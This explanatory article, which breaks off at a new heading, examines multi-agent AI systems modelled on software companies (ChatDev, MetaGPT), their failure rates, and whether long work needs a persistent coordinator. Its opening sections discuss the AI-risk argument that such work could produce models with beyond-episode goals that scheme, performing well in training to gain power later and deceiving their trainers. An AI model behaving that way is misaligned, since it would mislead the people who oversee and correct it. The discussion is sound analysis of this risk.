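# Multi-agent AI systems modeled on software teams and research labs, and whether long work needs a coordinator

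## What would it mean for long AI work to need a coordinator?

A multi-agent AI system runs several copies of a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and passes work between them. Since 2023, researchers and companies have modeled many of these systems on human organizations. Some imitate a software firm, with copies acting as programmer, tester and manager. Others imitate a research laboratory, with one copy proposing hypotheses and another running the experiments. The builders hope that a group organized this way can finish work too long or too varied for one copy.

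How much leadership such a group needs is a practical question for engineers, but it also bears on a dispute about AI risk. Some people who expect advanced AI to be dangerous think that long and valuable work requires an AI that persistently pursues a goal, and that such an AI might deceive the people who train it.

### One request and three instances

Suppose someone types, "Make a snake game for my six-year-old." An ordinary computer program, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, receives the request. The scaffold determines which copy of the model runs, what input that copy gets and where its output goes. It starts one copy and gives it the request, along with an instruction to act as designer and write a specification. A running copy with its own conversation is a model instance, and the bounded job in its instructions is its role.

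The designer writes a half-page specification for a snake game with a twenty-by-twenty grid, arrow keys to steer, and an apple that makes the snake longer. The game ends when the snake hits a wall. The scaffold saves the specification, starts a second instance as programmer, and pastes the text into its conversation. The programmer writes the code. A third instance, the tester, reads the specification, runs the code, and reports that the snake can reverse through its own body. The scaffold sends the report to the programmer, allows at most three rounds of repairs, and delivers the game. This scaffold is a pipeline because people fixed the order of the steps in advance. ChatDev, a 2023 system that imitates a software company, works in much the same way.

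All three instances can run on the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but each has different text to work from. An instance can take into account only what fits in its context window, which holds a limited amount of text. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls the craft of choosing what goes in "context engineering". In the example, the designer writes a specification that leaves out the fact that the child is six, and once the designer finishes, no instance has the child's age in its window. The specification doesn't include a slow snake or forgiving walls either, so the programmer builds a fast game, the tester finds that it matches the specification, and the child loses in four seconds.

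A snake game fits comfortably in one context window, so one instance could have written all of it, but three weeks of work will not fit. The engineer Addy Osmani notes in *Long-running Agents* that even a window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) fills up, and that the quality of a model's work declines well before it is full. Each new session starts blank. Anthropic's November 2025 post *Effective harnesses for long running agents* compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

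The term "episode" applies to training, the earlier process in which developers adjust a model's weights by rewarding some behavior and penalizing other behavior. An episode is the period within which the results of a model's actions affect its training. If developers train a model on one-hour programming jobs and reward it when the code passes its tests at the end, the episode is an hour, as long as nothing that happens later affects the training. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that some training methods reward a model for effects beyond the unit its developers had in mind, so the length of an episode depends on how the training actually works, whatever the developers call an episode.

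A model can still learn a beyond-episode goal, meaning one that extends past the end of its training episodes. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes, but it learns the goal of collecting gold coins over all time. The two goals may produce the same behavior and earn the same reward within the ten minutes.

A project can last much longer than the episodes a model was trained on. For example, a three-week project might consist of several hundred sessions, each run by an instance trained only on episodes of an hour or less.

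### The argument in four premises

Scheming, in Carlsmith's sense, means performing well in training as a way to gain power later. The argument that connects it with long work goes like this:

1. The most valuable tasks are long.
2. Long tasks need something that keeps steering toward the outcome.
3. A model that does this steering will tend to have goals that reach past its episode.
4. Goals that reach past the episode make scheming possible.

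If all four hold, then the ordinary commercial wish for useful AI pushes developers toward models that could scheme.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Many customers would pay for an AI that made their company as profitable as possible over the next year, which is Carlsmith's example. The fourth is nearly true by definition, since a model that cares about nothing after the episode has no reason to behave well now to gain power later. The premise is only that scheming becomes possible. To scheme, the model would also have to understand that it is in training and conclude that performing well there leads to power.

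Most of the disagreement concerns the two premises in the middle. The case for premise 2 begins with the obstacles that nobody foresees in a long project, such as a software library that does not work or an experiment that comes out the wrong way. A plan written on the first day would need a branch for every combination of outcomes. Ten surprises with three possible outcomes each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, branches, and real projects have far more than ten. So something has to look at what happened and repeatedly revise the plan, keeping the same goal, until the work is done.

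Even if we grant all of that, premise 2 does not establish premise 3. Premise 3 requires a model to do the steering, but premise 2 can be true if a program, a folder of tests or a person does it.

"Need" is also ambiguous. It could mean that long work is impossible without such steering, or only that the work costs more and turns out worse without it. The weaker claim is probably enough for the argument, because competing developers will tend to build whatever works best. The AI researcher Richard Ngo relies on a version of it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), where he argues that weaker and more limited AI components are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

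### What firms and laboratories can and cannot settle

Both sides appeal to human organizations. Firms and laboratories complete enormous projects by dividing them into bounded jobs, and the person who runs the payroll does not have to understand the product. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) describes AI research itself as a set of loosely coupled tasks, such as designing benchmarks or chips, none of which requires universal competence. But firms also have founders, and laboratories have lead scientists who pursue one question for a decade, even when grants are rejected and students leave. Ngo doubts that every task can be divided. To write his reply to Drexler, he had to hold an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he kept revising it as he wrote.

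Human organizations are weaker evidence for either side than they seem, because people who divide up work also have memories and wants. Even someone with a very narrow job remembers last month, hears from colleagues that the product has changed, and wants the company to survive. We therefore can't tell from a successful firm whether it could have done without the division of labor, the memory, or the wants. In AI systems, engineers can separate the three.

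### Dividing, persisting and pursuing

A coordinator, in the broad sense, is whatever divides the work, assigns it and decides when it is finished. It can be a model, a program or a person. Three properties matter, and a coordinator may have any of them without the others.

A coordinator may divide the work. The scaffold in the snake example does this with a fixed list of three jobs. A planner, an instance that breaks a goal into tasks for other instances (the workers), does it more flexibly. It can write its list and then shut down permanently. Dividing the work can help on its own. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did 2.8% better on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, when it could start helper instances with fresh context windows than in the best single-agent runs.

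A coordinator may persist, which means keeping the same working state through the whole task. Persistence alone is unimpressive, because an instance that only took notes for all three weeks would have it.

Or it may be goal-directed, changing its plans when obstacles appear to reach the same outcome. An instance that runs for only an hour can be fully goal-directed within that hour. For example, an instance told to get the game running finds that the graphics library is missing and writes a substitute, but its run ends before anyone plays the game.

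Goal-directed behavior doesn't show what a model's own goals are. If the same instance is told to delete the game, it will work around whatever prevents deletion. Its goal comes from the instructions and lasts only as long as they do. The argument about scheming requires a goal that training has left in the weights and that persists when the instructions change. It is hard to tell these two kinds of goal apart by watching a single project go well.

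### Five places to keep a goal

For a project to stay on course for weeks while instances come and go, something has to preserve its goal. This can be a fixed program, one long-lived instance, shared files and tests, a series of fresh instances that all receive the same instructions, or people. For example, the snake game might grow into an online game for thousands of players, with three weeks to build it.

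In a fixed program, the goal exists only as an order of steps. A person decided that design comes before code and code before testing, and following that order moves the work toward a finished game. This arrangement is predictable and takes little computation, but it cannot change the plan. If the design depends on a networking method that cannot handle thousands of players, the program will pass the code between programmer and tester until it reaches the limit on rounds, then deliver whatever exists.

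One long-lived instance is the closest match to the coordinator in the argument. It received the original request, remembers why it dropped the first networking method, and can change the plan on the ninth day. But its context window is limited. The scaffold can free space by removing old material, such as the results of searches that no longer matter, but each removal could also delete the detail about the six-year-old. By the third week the instance may be working largely from summaries, which would make its memory more like a file.

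Engineers often use actual files to carry the goal from one session to the next. InfoQ (2026), reporting on an Anthropic scaffold that gives planning, generation and evaluation to separate agents, quotes the practitioner Artem Bredikhin as saying that "every new context window is amnesia". His remedy is a structured list of features, required tests, progress saved in small steps, and a start-up script that gives every session a working program to begin from. The goal becomes a list of things that do not work yet, so any instance can pick up the next item without knowing the history. However, the list can only direct work toward what somebody wrote on it, and tests that check whether the snake moves in a snake game do not measure whether the game is fun.

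A scaffold can keep long work directed at one goal by ending an instance every few hours and starting another with the same opening instruction, perhaps "Finish the online game described in this folder." Each new instance reviews the work so far, judges what remains to be done, and changes the plan if necessary, whereas an instance following a strict feature list takes the next item. In practice, this arrangement nearly always relies on files as well. The series as a whole pursues the goal for three weeks, although no instance runs longer than an afternoon. It is debatable whether the series is a single agent. Carlsmith, discussing a planner that cares only about the reward for its next suggestion, thinks "a succession of distinct agents" may be the better description.

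People can also keep control of the goal, as they do in most commercial work. The customer tries the game each evening, says it is too fast for a child, and sets the next day's priorities. Drexler expects people to keep making such strategic decisions, because speed matters less and people can evaluate advice before acting on it. Ngo expects pressure to hand these decisions to AI, because companies would otherwise be paying for a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice.

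Real systems mix these arrangements, often all five. One way to find where a system keeps its goal is to imagine removing each keeper in turn and see which removal would leave the project without direction.

### What would count as evidence

To test premise 2 in the form that matters to the argument about scheming, researchers could give two groups of instances of the same model the same long task and the same budget. One group would have a persistent, goal-directed instance in charge, while the other would work from files, tests and fresh instances. The premise would be considerably stronger if the first group finished and the second drifted off task or stalled, and if the gap widened as the tasks got longer. It would be weaker if groups of short-lived instances regularly finished long and valuable work with the goal stored outside the instances.

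Single successes and failures are much weaker evidence. A leaderless group may fail because its model writes bad code, and a group with a leader may succeed because the leader divided the work sensibly at the start, which doesn't require the leader to persist or to have a goal of its own. If people stepped in every day to correct a project's course, they were steering it, so the case supports premise 2 but not premise 3.

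The kind of task matters a lot. Translating a program into another programming language comes with an excellent verifier, an automatic check of whether the work is correct, because the new version has to pass every test that the old one passed. The tests cover nearly the whole goal, so a coordinator would probably have little left to do. Success at such a task counts against premise 2 for similar work, but it is weak evidence about starting a company or choosing a research question, where nobody can write the tests in advance.

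Results can also become outdated as models change. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit of its context window. The engineers added resets to the scaffold so that the model could start again with a clean window. Anthropic now uses this fix to show how assumptions about a model's weaknesses can become outdated as models improve. A coordinator may turn out to be a similar fix, necessary for one generation of models and unnecessary overhead for the next, or better models may make better use of one.

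## How do ChatDev and MetaGPT run a software company of models?

ChatDev and MetaGPT, which came out within weeks of each other in the summer of 2023, set the pattern for AI systems organized like companies. Researchers at Tsinghua University and several partner institutions built ChatDev. DeepWisdom, a company in Shenzhen, built MetaGPT with academic co-authors. Each system turns a request of a line or two into a small working program by passing it through a series of model instances with job titles such as chief technology officer, architect and tester. People wrote the order of these steps into the scaffold beforehand.

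### ChatDev's chain of conversations

A model that has to write a whole program at once tends to leave functions empty and omit libraries its code depends on. In *Communicative Agents for Software Development*, Qian, Cong and colleagues (2023) attribute these errors to the vagueness of such a large task and the lack of anyone to question the result. They built ChatDev to address both problems. It follows the waterfall model, an old way of running software projects in which each phase ends before the next begins. The first version had four phases: design, coding, testing and documentation.

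ChatDev splits each phase into small jobs and gives each job to a pair of model instances. The instructor describes what is needed, the assistant proposes a solution, and they go back and forth until they agree. The researchers call the sequence of conversations a chat chain.

Before a conversation starts, the scaffold gives each instance a prompt with its job title, the task, the answer format and some habits to avoid, such as repeating instructions back. Both instances see the full conversation so far at every turn. The conversation ends when the scaffold detects a decision written in the agreed format. If the two agree but don't use the format, the scaffold starts a new conversation with the record of the old one and a prompt to state the conclusion. This happened slightly more than once per program on average. The pairs also tended to thank each other repeatedly after everything was settled.

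An assistant with too little information will often guess, so the researchers added a step in which the instructor and assistant swap roles. For example, if the instructor only tells the programmer to "implement everything" that is missing from some code, the programmer fills in functions that were meant to stay empty. With the swap, one instance first asks which functions are missing. The roles then switch back, and the programmer receives a specific list. A revised version of the paper, Qian's *ChatDev* (2024), generalized this into a rule called communicative dehallucination, under which the assistant asks for the details it lacks, such as the exact name of a missing library, before answering. Without the rule, the programs scored lower on every measure.

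The revised version also distinguishes two kinds of memory. Short-term memory records the current conversation, while long-term memory carries over only the solutions from earlier phases. This keeps each prompt short but loses anything the pair discussed and left out of the solution.

### A board game, from request to manual

Qian and colleagues print extracts from a run that began with the request to "design a basic Gomoku game". In Gomoku, two players each try to line up five stones on a board.

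In ChatDev, the models playing the chief executive and the chief product officer first discuss what kind of product to make. Each is given its job title, the user's request and that question. The product officer suggests a desktop application, the chief executive praises the idea, and the conversation ends when one of them writes an end marker followed by the words "Desktop Application".

Next, the chief executive asks the chief technology officer for a programming language. The technology officer proposes Python with Pygame, a library for making games, but the closing line of the conversation contains only the word "Python". The programmer later picks a different graphics toolkit, Tkinter. The Pygame suggestion was lost, like the six-year-old in the snake example, though this time the loss did no harm because either toolkit can draw a Gomoku board.

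In a brainstorming conversation, the executives propose custom themes, avatars and special moves. Then they drift into talk of assigning a development team and setting milestones, which nothing in the system can act on. Neither writes the end marker, so the scaffold starts its fresh conversation, which returns a list of three ideas.

The technology officer starts the coding phase by telling the programmer to implement every detail of the design. The programmer works from the request and the earlier decisions, and writes separate pieces of code for the board, the rules and the window. The function that should report whether the game is over contains only a placeholder. The scaffold allows up to five attempts to fill such gaps. A designer instance then lists six images, an outside image generator draws them, and the programmer adds them to the window. From here on, the instances see only the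 latest version of the code.

The reviewer reads that version and names the single most important problem. It finds that the functions for detecting a winner and a full board are empty, and the programmer fills them in. The two can have at most five such exchanges.

To test the program, the scaffold runs it. It crashes because the main file refers to a game component that it never imported. The tester explains the error message, and the programmer adds the import. The program then runs without an error, and testing ends. No instance plays the game in these extracts, so a version that declared a winner after four stones would also have passed.

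The last conversations produce the documentation. The technology officer has the programmer list the libraries the game needs, and the list includes both Pygame and Tkinter, along with pandas, a data-analysis library with no obvious use in a board game. The chief executive then has the product officer write a user manual. After that, the chain of conversations ends and the scaffold delivers the game.

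The 2024 version simplified the stopping rule for conversations about code. A job ends when two rounds leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds at most.

### What ChatDev achieved

In the first evaluation, Qian and colleagues gave 70 requests to ChatDev, running on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The average program took 410 seconds to produce, cost about 30 cents, and had 132 lines of code in four files. About 87% of the programs ran. Half of the failures happened because the model's limit on output length cut off the code of larger programs, and the other half because libraries were missing or in the wrong version.

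The instances mostly caught clerical errors. Unwritten functions accounted for 35% of the reviewers' comments and missing imports for another 20%. Nearly half of the bugs testers reported were modules the program could not find. Such checks become less useful as models make these mistakes less often.

The first evaluation of ChatDev did not compare it with other systems. For the 2024 version, Qian and the co-authors compared it with MetaGPT and with GPT-Engineer, which uses a single agent, on requests from a collection of 1,200 they had assembled. They measured completeness, the share of programs that contain no placeholder code; executability, the share that run straight away; and consistency, a numerical estimate of how closely the code matches the request in meaning. They multiplied the three to get a quality score.

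| System | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer | 0.502 | 0.358 | 0.789 | 0.142 |
| MetaGPT | 0.483 | 0.415 | 0.760 | 0.152 |
| ChatDev | 0.560 | 0.880 | 0.802 | 0.395 |

ChatDev's lead comes almost entirely from executability. The three systems hardly differ in consistency, and 44% of ChatDev's programs still contained placeholders. None of the measures shows whether a program does what the user asked. However, people who compared the results side by side preferred ChatDev's programs to MetaGPT's in 88% of cases and to GPT-Engineer's in 90%. GPT-4 chose ChatDev's programs less often, in 57% and 77% of cases respectively.

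The researchers also scored the work at intermediate points. Quality was 0.25 after the first draft of the code and rose to 0.37 once the programmer had filled in the gaps. Review added almost nothing. Testing raised the score to 0.40, mainly because more programs ran.

Quality fell most, from 0.395 to 0.221, when the researchers removed the role descriptions from the prompts but kept the conversations. A programmer built graphical interfaces when its description mentioned a preference for them, and otherwise used plain text commands. A reviewer told to be careful about bugs found more of them. The result shows that specific instructions helped GPT-3.5. It doesn't prove that the work needs separate agents, because a single instance could follow the same instructions one after another.

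### MetaGPT replaces conversation with paperwork

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) distrust conversation as a way for models to work together. In *MetaGPT*, they compare a chain of chatting models to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes around a circle. They also mock the small talk of role-playing agents, such as a product manager asking how everyone is and an architect asking about lunch. They instead borrow the standard operating procedure from firms, a written routine that sets out who does what and what each person hands over.

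MetaGPT has five roles, and each must produce a document or code in a set format. One example in the paper starts from a request for a color meter, a tool that shows the red, green and blue values of the color under the mouse. The product manager writes a requirements document, in which it restates the request, lists the goals, describes what users might want and reviews five competing products, criticizing one for a cluttered interface. The architect then writes a technical design, in which it chooses libraries, lists four files and diagrams how the parts call one another. The design also has a field for unclear points, where the architect writes that the requirement is clear.

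The project manager then breaks the design into tasks, one for each code file. The engineer writes the files, and the quality assurance engineer writes tests for them.

All documents go into a shared message pool. Each role subscribes to the kinds of message it needs, so the architect receives the product manager's documents and can ignore the test reports. An instance starts work when everything it depends on has arrived in the pool, so nobody has to tell it to begin. The engineer can look up the original requirements without asking the product manager. The system's designers set the order of work by choosing these dependencies.

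In early versions of MetaGPT, instances reviewed code without running it and missed errors. So Hong and colleagues added a loop in which the engineer writes and runs tests for its own code. If a test fails, the engineer checks the code against the requirements and the design, fixes it and reruns the tests. The loop ends when the tests pass or after three retries.

### What MetaGPT's results measured

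Hong and colleagues first tested MetaGPT on two standard sets of small programming problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (427). Each problem requires the model to write one short piece of Python, which is checked by automatic tests. Using GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval and 87.7% of MBPP at the first attempt, better than any earlier system in the comparison. The figure they use for GPT-4 alone on HumanEval is 67%, so the company of models appears to add nearly 19 percentage points.

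The appendix makes the gain look much smaller. When the researchers ran GPT-4 alone and extracted the code from its answers properly, it averaged 81.2% over five runs. The loop that runs and repairs code added 4.2 points to MetaGPT's score, so without it the system would have scored about 81.7%. On these short problems, the product manager, the architect and their documents seem to have added almost nothing.

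That may be because a single function leaves little for an architect to design. To test larger work, Hong and colleagues wrote 70 software tasks and compared frameworks on seven of them, including Snake, Flappy Bird and a program for managing customer records. They scored each program from 1 (failure) to 4 (flawless). MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25, while three more general frameworks, AutoGPT, LangChain and AgentVerse, scored 1 on every task. MetaGPT's programs were about three times as long as ChatDev's and needed an average of 0.83 manual corrections, compared with 2.5 for ChatDev's. Across all 70 tasks, a version of MetaGPT without the repair loop averaged 3.36.

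So each team found its own system clearly better than the other's. The underlying model may explain part of the difference, because ChatDev's evaluation used GPT-3.5, and MetaGPT's score on five of the tasks fell from 3.8 to 2.8 when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4. The teams also chose different tasks and measured different things. We can't tell from either comparison which way of organizing a company works better.

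MetaGPT tested more directly what the division of labor adds by removing whole roles, but only on two tasks.

| Roles at work | Lines of code | Manual corrections | Score (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 83 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Engineer, product manager | 112 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 143 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 205 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
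| All four | 191 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The full team cost $1.39, compared with 92 cents for the engineer alone, and did far better. The project manager, whose job is to divide the work, improved the score only when an architect had produced a design to divide. But the lone engineer's score of 1.0 is suspiciously low for a model that solves four out of five HumanEval problems unaided. Perhaps it did badly because its instructions were written for an engineer who is given a design and a task list, and it had neither. A fairer comparison would have been a single instance with the same budget, told to write the requirements, the design and the code in turn.

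These results came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models that developers have long since replaced, and later tests of the same idea were less favorable. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (Shafin, Rafi and colleagues, 2025) tested a waterfall team of a requirements engineer, an architect, a developer and a tester on 100 Python tasks. Each task called for a whole class, which is a bundle of related functions that share data. Compared with simply asking the model for the code, using the team lowered the share of correct programs by 37.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 39.8% for DeepSeek-Chat, but raised it by 9.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

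The team's code was tidier and had fewer missing pieces, but it more often did the wrong thing. Leaving out the requirements or design stage changed little. This fits poorly with MetaGPT's emphasis on requirements and design documents, but the tasks already specified which functions to write, so the early stages had less to do. A later study examined why and how often teams of this kind go wrong, and sorted their failures into types.

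### Both projects by 2026

Neither project still presents a simulated software company as its most advanced work. OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0* page describes abilities that the original system lacked. From November 2023 it could continue from existing code, and from January 2024 its agents could apply lessons from earlier tasks to new ones. The developers added networks of more than a thousand agents in June 2024 and, in 2025, a coordinator they had trained to choose which agent acts next. Version 2.0, released on January 7, 2026, is a general platform on which users draw their own workflows without writing code. The virtual company with its chief executive remains available in a legacy branch and as one template alongside others for making charts, 3D models and research reports.

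Cheng reports in *From MetaGPT to Atoms* that DeepWisdom launched a commercial version of MetaGPT, called MGX, in February 2025 and renamed it Atoms on January 13, 2026. The company says that by September 2025 users were generating more than 10,000 applications a day with it. The product still passes work between agents with roles such as researcher, product manager and engineer, but its makers now aim beyond software, promising "a company ready to turn a profit" on the Atoms website. As of May 2026, beam's *Is FoundationAgents/MetaGPT still actively maintained?* (2026) listed the last change to the open-source MetaGPT code as January 21, eight days after the renaming.

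DeepWisdom's founder, Wu Chenglin, runs the human company differently. Wu told the interviewer that rigid divisions of labor had created hidden costs in earlier jobs. According to Cheng, DeepWisdom has fewer than 15 core employees, who work across all of the software to minimize handoffs.

### Who is in charge

The prompt for ChatDev's chief executive describes the role as a "leader, manager, and executor" responsible for policy and strategy, but the role's actual duties are small. It helps choose the kind of product and the programming language, joins a brainstorm and asks for a manual. It takes no part in coding or testing, and it cannot change the order of the phases, send work back or decide that the project is finished. The chief executive is one more role with limited duties, and another instance could ask the same few questions if it were removed, but no conversation would start without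 the scaffold.

In both systems the coordinator, in the broad sense, is therefore mostly the program. *Think-on-Process* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) criticizes existing systems for fixing the development process rigidly in code, and ChatDev for having phases that cannot change to suit the project. ChatDev's lead author, Chen Qian, co-wrote that paper. The MetaGPT paper's appendix similarly acknowledges that real teams often change their procedures as they go.

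Models do some of the coordination. MetaGPT's project manager acts as a limited planner, dividing the work into tasks once and making no decisions after that. ChatDev's tester and programmer pursue a goal when they keep changing the code until an error goes away, as does MetaGPT's engineer in its repair loop. These efforts each last a few minutes, and the scaffold controls when they give up.

Both systems have limited ways of handling repeated failure. If a ChatDev program keeps failing its tests, the scaffold restarts development from the beginning, which happened as many as five times in some runs. MetaGPT's engineer stops after three retries. Neither paper describes an instance whose job is to work out why a plan failed and choose a better one.

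Lin and colleagues let a model choose the phases for each request, so that a simple program might skip design and a complicated one might get an extra review. The models sometimes invented phases, such as one called "UsernameSet", or put testing before coding. To avoid such mistakes, the scaffold recorded how often each sequence led to a program that compiled, and used the successful sequences to guide the next choice. The model does more of the planning this way, but once the work begins, ChatDev follows the chosen sequence to the end.

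These rigid arrangements could succeed partly because the tasks were short. In ChatDev's first evaluation, the longest run took 17 minutes and the longest program had 359 lines. In the 2024 comparison, ChatDev averaged about two and a half minutes and 144 lines. MetaGPT averaged nine minutes and 251 lines on its own software tasks. In ChatDev's first evaluation, the models wrote an average of 11,567 tokens per program, which would have fit in a single instance's 16,000-token window.

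Qian and colleagues themselves expect trouble with large software, because the agents struggle to settle implementation details on their own and the reviewers and testers cannot find the defects in the time they have. A small task also makes the goal easier to preserve. "Design a basic Gomoku game" is short enough for the scaffold to include the whole request in every prompt, and few surprises that would call for a new plan can arise in seven minutes.

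## Why do these software teams break down, and does stronger leadership help?

ChatDev and MetaGPT sometimes turned a one-line request into a working program, but they often delivered software that did not do what the user had asked. A stronger coordinator should fix most of these failures if weak leadership is the main cause, but far fewer if the main cause is something else, such as testers that approve broken programs. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes in the records of 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems, including these two. Other researchers have since compared teams with a leader, teams without one, and single agents.

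### What goes wrong

Cemri and colleagues began with records of 150 runs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines of text each. Expert annotators read them and built a list of failures from what they saw. Three annotators then separately labeled some of the same runs, compared their answers and rewrote the definitions until they mostly agreed. Their final agreement was 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

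Reading all 1,642 runs this way would have taken too long, so OpenAI's o1 model labeled the rest using the same definitions. On a sample that people had also labeled, o1 gave the same answer 94% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because most types of failure are absent from most runs and "no" is usually the right answer. On the scale that corrects for chance, o1 scored 0.77. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that a failed run can have several interacting causes, and that automatic labels do not show which one was decisive.

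The list has 14 types of failure in three groups. System design problems make up 44.2% of the failures, misunderstandings and mismatches between agents 32.3%, and problems with checking the work 23.5%. The last column of the table is a rough judgment that goes beyond the taxonomy.

| Failure | Group | Share | Could a coordinator prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating finished steps | Design | 15.7% | Yes |
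| Reasoning one way and acting another | Between agents | 13.2% | No |
| Not knowing when to stop | Design | 12.4% | Yes |
| Disobeying the task's requirements | Design | 11.8% | Partly |
| Checking the work wrongly | Checking | 9.1% | No |
| Checking too little or not at all | Checking | 8.2% | Partly |
| Drifting off the task | Between agents | 7.4% | Yes |
| Failing to ask for clarification | Between agents | 6.8% | Partly |
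| Stopping too early | Checking | 6.2% | Yes |
| Losing the conversation history | Design | 2.8% | Yes |
| Restarting a conversation for no reason | Between agents | 2.2% | Yes |
| Ignoring another agent's input | Between agents | 1.9% | Partly |
| Disobeying the role | Design | 1.5% | Partly |
| Withholding information | Between agents | 0.85% | Partly |

By this sorting, a coordinator that keeps track of the project could have prevented about 47% of the failures. Preventing many of them doesn't require a model. A scaffold can count how often a step has run and stop it from looping, and it can save the conversation history to a file.

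Another 31% are failures that a coordinator might catch, depending on what it checked. In one case, ChatDev was asked for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", but produced one that requires pairs of coordinates. A coordinator would have noticed the error if it had compared the finished game with the request, but not if it had only checked whether each phase had ended.

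The remaining 22% of failures happen inside a single instance. An instance works out the right next step and then does something else, or a tester runs the wrong check and approves the result. Another ChatDev chess program passed its checks because the code ran, even though the game did not follow the rules of chess. A coordinator that relies on the tester's report will make the same mistake. Fixing this requires a better verifier, such as one that plays through a few known games and compares the positions.

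### A supervisor that gave up

Several of the seven systems already had an agent in charge. HyperAgent, which repairs software, has a planner that directs three specialists. A system built for AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as email, music and a phone, has a supervisor that sends requests to a separate agent for each app.

Cemri and colleagues print part of a failed AppWorld run. The supervisor needs the phone agent to log in to the user's phone account, and it supplies the user's email address as the username. The phone agent reads in the app's documentation that the username should be a phone number, but does not tell the supervisor. The login fails, and the supervisor does not ask what format the username should have. After several more attempts, the supervisor marks the task as failed.

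This team had a supervisor that was present from beginning to end and had the authority to decide what happened next. It lacked one fact that was in the phone agent's context window, and it could have learned that fact by asking one question. More memory of the project would not have helped. To be goal-directed as well as persistent, the supervisor needed to treat the failed login as an obstacle to investigate.

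### Giving ChatDev's managers the last word

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, using GPT-4o throughout. They tested each version on 32 requests for small programs.

In the original version, either agent in a conversation could end it, and subordinates sometimes made decisions that belonged to their superiors. For example, the chief product officer occasionally decided the product's whole direction without the chief executive. The first fix was to rewrite the role descriptions so that only the senior agent could end a conversation. The share of successful programs rose from 25.0% to 34.4%.

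The second repair replaced ChatDev's one-way sequence of phases with a loop. The agents kept revising the program until the chief technology officer confirmed that the programmer had dealt with every review comment, or the loop reached a fixed limit. The success rate rose to 40.6%.

Those percentages represent 8, 11 and 13 programs out of 32, so luck could explain much of the difference. Besides changing the chain of command, the loop gave the team extra rounds of work and a definition of "finished". A version with the same extra rounds but no sign-off would have shown how much the officer mattered. Even with the loop, 19 of the 32 programs failed. On HumanEval, the set of short programming problems that MetaGPT's designers also used, the two repairs raised ChatDev's score only from 89.6% to 90.3% and 91.5%.

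A similar experiment with AG2, a framework in which agents solve mathematics problems by conversation, gave mixed results. One version had a solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the discussion. With GPT-4, the score rose from 84.75% to 85.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. With GPT-4o, it rose from 84.25% to 88.8%. Just rewriting the instructions to include a checking step worked at least as well, scoring 89.75% with GPT-4 and 89.0% with GPT-4o.

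### When a team beats a single agent

Comparisons between multi-agent systems usually change several things at once, including the prompts, the tools and the amount of computation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT held these constant and varied the structure of the team. They tested 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

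A single agent was the baseline. In an independent team, several agents worked on the task without communicating, and the scaffold joined their answers. In a centralized team, an orchestrator divided the task, tracked the workers' progress and combined their results. In a decentralized team, the agents had no leader and debated until they reached a consensus. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and also let the workers talk to each other.

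The table gives average success rates on five of the six benchmarks.

| Task | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator | Team of equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Hard web searches | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |

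The sixth benchmark consists of command-line tasks, such as administering a system. A single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time, while a team with an orchestrator succeeded 27.8% of the time.

The kind of task mattered far more than whether the team had a leader. A question about a company's finances is easy to divide among agents. One agent reads the news and regulatory decisions, another searches the company's official filings, a third considers how the business would change, and the orchestrator combines their findings. A single agent with the same budget has to do these tasks one after another and runs out of budget before it can examine each in depth.

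Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps: looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place, and crafting the wall. Centralized teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. They used their budget on messages about these trivial subtasks. Independent teams did even worse, succeeding 17.0% of the time, 70% below the single agent's rate.

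The team with an orchestrator does slightly better on finance and software repair, and the team of equals does better on the other three tasks in the table. Leaderless teams gained almost as much in finance, so the large gain there came from dividing the work rather than from central direction by itself.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is little left to gain and coordination still adds overhead. On the two programming tests, this rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark. But its statistical support is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. The result that survived the strictest checks was that teams tend to do well on tasks where single agents also do well, while the direct evidence for shrinking gains was only suggestive after the same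 checks.

The experiment also provides little evidence about long work. Each attempt used an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning, a few pages of text, and teams had to split that budget among their members. No agent came close to filling its context window, so the experiment didn't test one of the best reasons for using several instances, which is that the work is too big for one.

### How large a team should be

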